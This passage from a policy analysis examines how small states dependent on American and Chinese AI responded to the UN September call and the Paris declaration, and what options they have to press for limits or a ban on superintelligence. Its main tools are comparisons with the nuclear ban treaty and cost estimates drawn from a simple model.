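Far more governments talked about AI than signed the call. At the end of the General Assembly's annual debate, its president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that many of them asked who designs the technology, who benefits and who bears the risks. If all 128 were member states, they made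 up about two-thirds of the UN, so dependent states are not simply silent about AI.

Most of the quoted complaints were about being left out. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize said well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services, but badly governed AI could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She was speaking at a Security Council session on AI that featured the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, not in the General Assembly debate.

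Belize and the Democratic Republic of the Congo belong to the nuclear ban treaty, so both have joined in shaming great powers before. In these remarks on AI, neither minister named a country or a company or described the projects as illegitimate. They wanted a say in the rules and a share of the technology. We would expect this from states that object to their dependence but still hope to benefit.

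Governments have reason to hope that AI will help their economies grow. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade in the right circumstances. The World Bank said in August that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on power, connectivity and skills. A minister who believes even part of this would hesitate to ask for a halt, regardless of how the United States might respond.

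Donald Trump told the same assembly that the fears were overblown, and compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming. He has also called AI risk a "hoax". So by asking for better governance of AI, Briceño and Wagner were already disagreeing with the American president, though they did not mention him.

The General Assembly has also voted against the United States on AI. In early 2026, the United States was reportedly almost alone in opposing the Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Nearly every government that took a side was therefore willing to differ from its main AI supplier. But a panel that writes reports costs American companies nothing, so the vote is probably as poor a guide to support for a ban as Vanuatu's resolution was to support for the charge on shipping.

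Small states also help run the UN's work on AI. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 members could take part, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, where a small state could easily propose something stronger than the September call.

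### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI executives and researchers that produced another declaration. The signatories were six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

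Five of the six states had already signed the September call. France had not, but the new text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the September call among the efforts that helped prepare for cooperation. France's support for the earlier call is therefore indirect and came seven weeks later.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. They set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and nobody has yet explained how anyone would enforce it.

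The Paris declaration is further from a ban campaign than the September call was, because the companies are partners in it. Finland, Norway and Bahrain are now named alongside OpenAI and Anthropic on a text that describes AI as an unprecedented driver of progress. Their leaders would find it awkward to declare the same companies' main projects illegitimate a year later. But the companies have also accepted a public standard, and a government could shame them for falling short of it. In Adler-Nissen's terms, they share the norm, and shaming affects such targets most.

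The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, but the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The American government would probably not have sent a cabinet member if it regarded such meetings as hostile, so it seems to tolerate calls for control, at least when its own companies support them.

Fifteen of the September signatories, including Germany, Singapore and Kenya, are missing from the Paris list. Many governments may not have been represented at the meeting, which had about fifty participants.

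### Who has asked for a halt

Campaign groups thought the September call too weak. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns against dangerous AI. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted every country to go further at once. He asked for:

- licences that companies must obtain before developing and releasing a system;
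- criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself;
- the exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

The last demand would be costly for a small state because the government would be cutting off its own supply. In the inequality, retaliation is a risk, but the loss from an exclusion is certain. If every foreign supplier of the state in the starting example failed the requirements, the state would lose 4% of GDP and replace half of that, leaving a loss of 2%, ten times the expected cost of campaigning. The loss would be much smaller if only one supplier failed, but a government that relied on that supplier would still have to explain the disruption to voters.

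In Berlin, Matthias Spielkamp, director of the civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, raised a different objection, arguing that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. His proposal is closer to stigmatization than anything in the call, because it treats the companies as wrongdoers. But it depends on the EU and Washington, and a country like Iceland or Moldova has no comparable power over OpenAI.

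Some political leaders have moved slightly from calling for control of AI towards calling for restraint in its development. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people stay in control.

Finnish President Stubb mentioned slowing AI development but rejected it, and the two governments translated his remarks differently. In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), he describes a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing development. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the third option is withdrawing. He chose cooperation in both versions.

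Governments have been bolder about autonomous weapons than about frontier AI. At a New York forum sponsored by six governments, the Future of Life Institute and others, ministers and UN officials called for talks on a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The nuclear comparison fits these weapons better than frontier AI, because few small states expect to gain much from weapons that choose their own targets. They can support strict rules on such weapons and still buy frontier AI models.

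### Why the wording was mild

Germany and Canada, which have more bargaining power than the twelve small states, signed the same text. If dependence on American and Chinese AI had made the small states cautious, the larger signatories should have wanted stronger words. This is only weak evidence against dependence as the main explanation, because Germany and Canada also depend on American chips. A joint statement also has to be acceptable to its most cautious signatory, so it doesn't show how much further the others would have gone. The text might have been the same if Germany had wanted a pause and Singapore had refused.

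The organizers' own remarks are more informative than the call, because other signatories could not edit them. Støre said on 16 September that if three heads of arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. That comparison is much closer to shaming than any sentence in the call. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would prefer an institution like the IAEA inside the UN, whereas the call only suggests exploring "an international institution". Both men therefore wanted or said something stronger than they published, although governments might be expected to ask for more when they speak in a large group.

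Stubb said he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the institution merely because it was under the UN. DCNews takes this as a reference to Trump. Stubb also argued that guardrails were in the interest of both China and the United States. The call came out three days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington, with AI expected on the agenda. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that both governments had rejected calls to slow AI development. The organizers did not ask for a slowdown or a UN agency, the two requests most likely to make Washington refuse.

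Mild wording can be the right choice even for a government that fears no retaliation. Stubb, for example, might think that a statement reduces the danger only if the United States and China eventually accept it. If he gives them a 10% chance of accepting testing and verification, which would lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, the mild text lowers it by an average of 0.1 points. If he gives them a 0.5% chance of accepting a ban, which would lower it by 5 points, a call for a ban lowers it by an average of only 0.025 points. These numbers are invented, but a call for a ban would do better only if a ban were much more effective or much easier to agree on than in this example. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty reasoned differently because they expected shame to influence the nuclear-armed states even if they didn't sign.

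Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave a similar reason. When an interviewer asked what an appeal would change, he conceded the point but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control frontier AI. Norway depends on those countries in that nothing will happen without their consent, and the same would be true for a state that used no AI. Micaelsen did not mention losing access to their models.

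The organizers also seem to believe what they signed. Stubb said neither he nor Støre was prophesying an apocalypse. He worried most about biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and robots that kill without human command. He thought the benefits of AI could be far greater if it stayed on the right course. Someone with these views would ask for testing and incident reports, but would have no particular reason to ban superintelligence. Micaelsen called AI a "fantastic technology" in the same interview where he demanded stronger regulation.

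Fear of the AI companies explains very little of the 20 governments' caution, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for slower development about a week earlier, in stronger terms than the governments used. Fear of Washington remains a possible explanation. American troops and warheads probably matter more than American chips to the twelve states on the list that are under the American nuclear umbrella. Finland joined NATO only in 2023, because of the threat from Russia.

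The signatories outside the alliance are therefore a better test of whether dependence on AI itself holds small states back. Singapore, Kenya, Moldova and Bahrain have no American nuclear guarantee to protect, but they have not joined the nuclear ban treaty either, so they have no record of shaming great powers. Ireland has such a record, having joined the treaty in 2020. It is also outside NATO and was in the top tier for chips. If dependence on suppliers were the only thing holding small states back, Ireland would be among the likeliest to ask for more than testing. In September it signed the same text as the other signatories. However, it also hosts the European headquarters of several large American technology companies, so it may have more to lose than its place in the top tier suggests.

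## Proposals for dependent states to act together

Ireland and the other September signatories asked for little, and each would have faced Washington or Beijing largely alone if it had asked for more. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways for dependent states to act together, but their proposals don't show which governments would adopt them. No group of governments appears to have done so.

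Most of the proposals address middle powers, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* distinguishes from the least developed nations by their working economies and bureaucracies. A government like Samoa's has to work out for itself how it could take part in plans designed for Japan or Germany.

### A ban without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, published in late 2025, proposes a binding agreement that does not need the United States or China at the start. Its designers expect that whoever first automates AI research will keep pulling ahead until nobody can resist them. Countries that cannot compete might then ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty afterwards, which the designers call the "Vassal's Wager". They think most middle powers would do better to stop everyone.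 Their agreement would work in four steps:

1. Middle powers sign first, and others can follow. Members accept a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. The agreement takes effect when its signatories account for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
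3. If an outsider's research crosses red lines set in advance, all members respond together. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The designers expect the trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the group grows, until one superpower joins to isolate the other. This depends on timing, because they concede that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it might accept even complete isolation for a while.

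The European Union and India together could roughly meet both thresholds without any other country. The EU produces about 17% of the world's GDP and has more than 5% of its people, while India produces between 3% and 4% of GDP and has almost 18% of the people. A country with a $20 billion economy would add less than 0.02% of world GDP. Small states would therefore add almost nothing to a campaign that relies on sanctions, though they could bring many votes to one that relies on shame.

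Joining would also cost a small state more than campaigning, because it would certainly have to give up American and Chinese AI services. In the starting example, losing them would cost 2% of GDP before any retaliation. Setting aside v, joining would be worthwhile only if the coalition lowered the chance of disaster by more than 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for a ban campaign. The cost would be lower if members could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

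The designers assume that if all members impose penalties at once, any retaliation will be spread across them. They accept that Washington could instead press members one at a time, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving the group. They also think only leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger would hold out.

The 20% rule protects early signatories, since they give up little until the agreement takes effect. A small state could sign at once and get much of the diplomatic credit. But a provider state would have the most reason to apply pressure just before the threshold is reached, as the United States did when the nuclear ban treaty was three ratifications short of taking effect.

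### Keeping current AI under a ban

A ban would harm a dependent state much less if the state could keep the AI it already uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would allow this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The United States and China would lead it. Its limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

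| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |
| Smaller training runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
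| Running existing models | Allowed, but clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in monitored facilities |

Some models already in wide use took more computation to train than the ceiling allows. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ministry could keep using such a model but could not commission a new one of that size. A government running one copy of Kimi K3 on two eight-chip H200 servers would be at the limit for unmonitored chips, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100.

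Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join a ban once they understand the risk. They would also offer security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanction countries that held out. A provider state would then be offering access in return for support for the ban.

Such a treaty could change the position of a government that counts on AI for growth. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 10% chance of disaster still opposed a ban, because continued development was worth 0.4% of GDP to it on average. If it could keep today's models under a ban, it would prefer the ban if those models added more than 0.4% of GDP, a fifteenth of the 6% it hoped to gain. A government that put the chance of disaster at 3% would prefer the ban only if they added more than 4.3%, nearly three-quarters of the 6%.

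The exemption would be most useful to governments that already take the danger seriously. It would also help ministers at home, because local firms that resell cloud services could keep their contracts.

But the exemption would reduce only what a state loses if the campaign succeeds. It would not protect the state from retaliation during the campaign. Small states also could not guarantee the exemption, because the companies and governments they were criticizing would control the supply. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

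The draft would also leave small states dependent on the same two governments, which would become their regulators as well as their suppliers. The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions a process for orderly withdrawal, but a state that left would face the export controls on outsiders.

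Researchers have modelled few parts of these plans, but one is whether Washington and Beijing might agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares the payoffs of racing and of a moratorium for rival superpowers, allowing for their capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty. A moratorium can serve a superpower's own interests if it expects to lose more from uncontrolled superintelligence than it would gain from supremacy. The researchers think the room for this is limited now but may be growing.

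The model covers superpowers but not the countries that buy AI from them, so it cannot show whether a small-state campaign would change the outcome. The paper also cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This matters because stigmatization works partly through voters in the targeted country.

### Strategies for securing access

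Other papers largely assume that frontier development will continue and examine how middle powers can keep access to it. The table shows the options left to a small state that makes no chips, machines or other scarce inputs.

| Strategy | What a state offers or does | What is left for a small state without such an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for frontier access | Chip supplies, data centres, investment, diplomatic support | Diplomatic support |
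| Modular sovereignty | Money, technology, energy, data, public purchasing | A share in proportion to its small contribution |
| Specialize | Dominates one part of the supply chain | Little, unless it can build such a position |
| Align | Commits itself to one provider state | Access, with less freedom to disagree |
| Share | Buys, builds and regulates jointly with partners | Membership of a regional group |
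| Hedge | Uses several suppliers and keeps the ability to switch | Open-weight models and flexible contracts, if it has the staff |

The plan to trade chips for access comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to superintelligence. It is meant for countries like Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its premise is that the United States needs them to beat China. They would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support in return for access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

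Forethought also suggests that allies could later demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that the United States could not take the chips and then withdraw access. If the United States still seemed about to dominate the world, allies would ask it to slow down or pause, and to build superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. Forethought doubts that the United States would agree to a pause, because a pause would require sacrifices and only postpone the problem.

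Only two parts of this plan are open to nearly every small state. A state can use so much American AI that companies would lose money by cutting it off, and it can support American foreign policy. But a country with a $20 billion economy that spent 1% of GDP on American AI would spend $200 million, probably too little for its suppliers to lobby hard on its behalf. A state that relied on diplomatic support instead would find it hard to condemn American AI projects at the same time.

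The Economist suggests a less political trade, in which AI developers promise a country the same models Americans get in return for data centres. A small state with spare electricity might do well from this trade, since the average wait for a grid connection is two years in the United States and three or more in Britain, Germany, India and South Korea. Hosting would give the state an asset it did not have before. But if developers trained frontier models there, the state would have to close the site to join a ban.

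Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool what needs scale, such as computing infrastructure and large training runs, while each country controls how it uses AI. Countries would receive access in proportion to their contributions. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and expects Washington to react, perhaps with licence conditions on chips or pressure through security ties. It recommends stockpiles, alternative suppliers and services that can move between clouds.

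Small states could benefit from these preparations, which would raise s for any member of the group. But Brookings wants the group to avoid confrontation and not to use its members' supply-chain positions to apply pressure, so it would be unlikely to sponsor a ban campaign.

The last four strategies come from Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Aligned states trade independence for guaranteed access and may have to accept the superpower's standards and values. The United Arab Emirates, the main example, gained access to advanced American models by offering capital and energy, which most small states lack. It also signed the September call, so an aligned state can still ask for testing.

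Chatham House suggests that sharing could suit small groups, such as Nordic or Gulf countries, because acting together makes it harder to isolate any one member. Sharing works best when members trust each other and can enforce discipline. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths, which assumes that every member has a strength to offer. Hedging needs skilled officials, and Chatham House names Singapore and Japan as suitable candidates. A poorer country could copy only the cheaper parts, such as refusing contracts that lock it into one supplier.

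Chatham House also counts regulatory and governance leadership as a source of international standing. This may be the most useful idea for small states that own no part of the AI supply chain, because they could still lead a campaign. Costa Rica, for example, presided over the negotiations for the nuclear ban treaty.

How much access matters depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, describes four possible worlds that differ in the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast progress with a large premium gives "Chokepoint World". The others are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

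The frontier premium plays much the same role as 1 − s in the inequality. If it is small, a state can criticize its supplier and fall back on open-weight models. In Chokepoint World it cannot, and Winter-Levy argues that holding a chokepoint is most valuable in the scenarios most dangerous for middle powers. States without one would be in the weakest position.

Dependent states might have the least reason to stay quiet in Chokepoint World, where Washington would restrict the best models for its own security reasons. A state that expected to be shut out anyway would risk little by campaigning. But if Washington admitted some governments to a higher tier, the rest would have more reason to stay quiet, since they could hope to earn promotion by behaving well.

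### Defection and access in return for silence

The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, said in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. The United States would benefit if they believed this. According to Marks in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, the political scientist Michael Beckley similarly concludes that most states will eventually have to choose a patron.

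A provider state might break up a coalition quite cheaply. In the earlier example of fifty states, each state's own contribution brought it a benefit worth 0.02% of its GDP. For a $20 billion economy that is $4 million, so a slightly larger gift of cloud credits would outweigh it. Buying off all fifty would cost about $200 million if each had an economy of that size. The real price would be higher, because governments also value their standing and might be ashamed to be seen taking the money.

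A coalition could make its members more expensive to buy off by agreeing that its commitments lapse if too many members leave. A member whose departure would end the campaign would then give up a benefit worth 1% of GDP, or $200 million. But the rule would also let a provider state end the campaign by buying off only a few members, so the coalition would need more members than the minimum required to keep the commitments in force.

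No published agreement appears to offer AI access in return for silence about frontier projects, though such an agreement might never be published. The closest thing in these papers is advice to align with a superpower or support American foreign policy. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* warns that a superpower could use such a relationship for coercion. It gives the example of the United States demanding trade and regulatory concessions from Britain despite their "special relationship".

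A coalition could offer its members AI access of its own. Brookings proposes making access to shared computing depend on continued contributions, so that members lose something by leaving. A ban campaign could do this cheaply by running a copy of an open-weight model for each member and cutting off any member that took a private deal. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a similar number of H200s would run one copy of Kimi K3, so chips for fifty such copies might cost somewhat more than $25 million.

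### Sovereignty spending and the race

A coalition that reduces its dependence by building frontier models would be doing what the campaign condemns. ECFR wants middle powers to pool the costs of frontier development, and the Brookings plan includes shared training runs. A small state that put money into such a project would be in a position more like France's or Britain's in the nuclear debate than Costa Rica's.

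Forethought itself warns that more powerful middle powers could lead to more racing, and that alerting them to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses a qualitative model to trace how the pursuit of national control feeds strategic competition. But the model assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power and leads to such competition, so it cannot confirm that this will happen.

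The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up would be doomed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. If so, middle powers would add little to the race directly. Their governments might still oppose a ban for years, to protect jobs and money already committed.

Small states can largely avoid this problem by spending on running models instead of training them. Both often use the same chips, so rivals might want assurance about their use, but a few servers in a ministry threaten no one. Small states could also promise never to train a model above a set size, much as non-possessors promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. They would give up almost nothing, and a provider state would find it harder to dismiss their campaign as envy.
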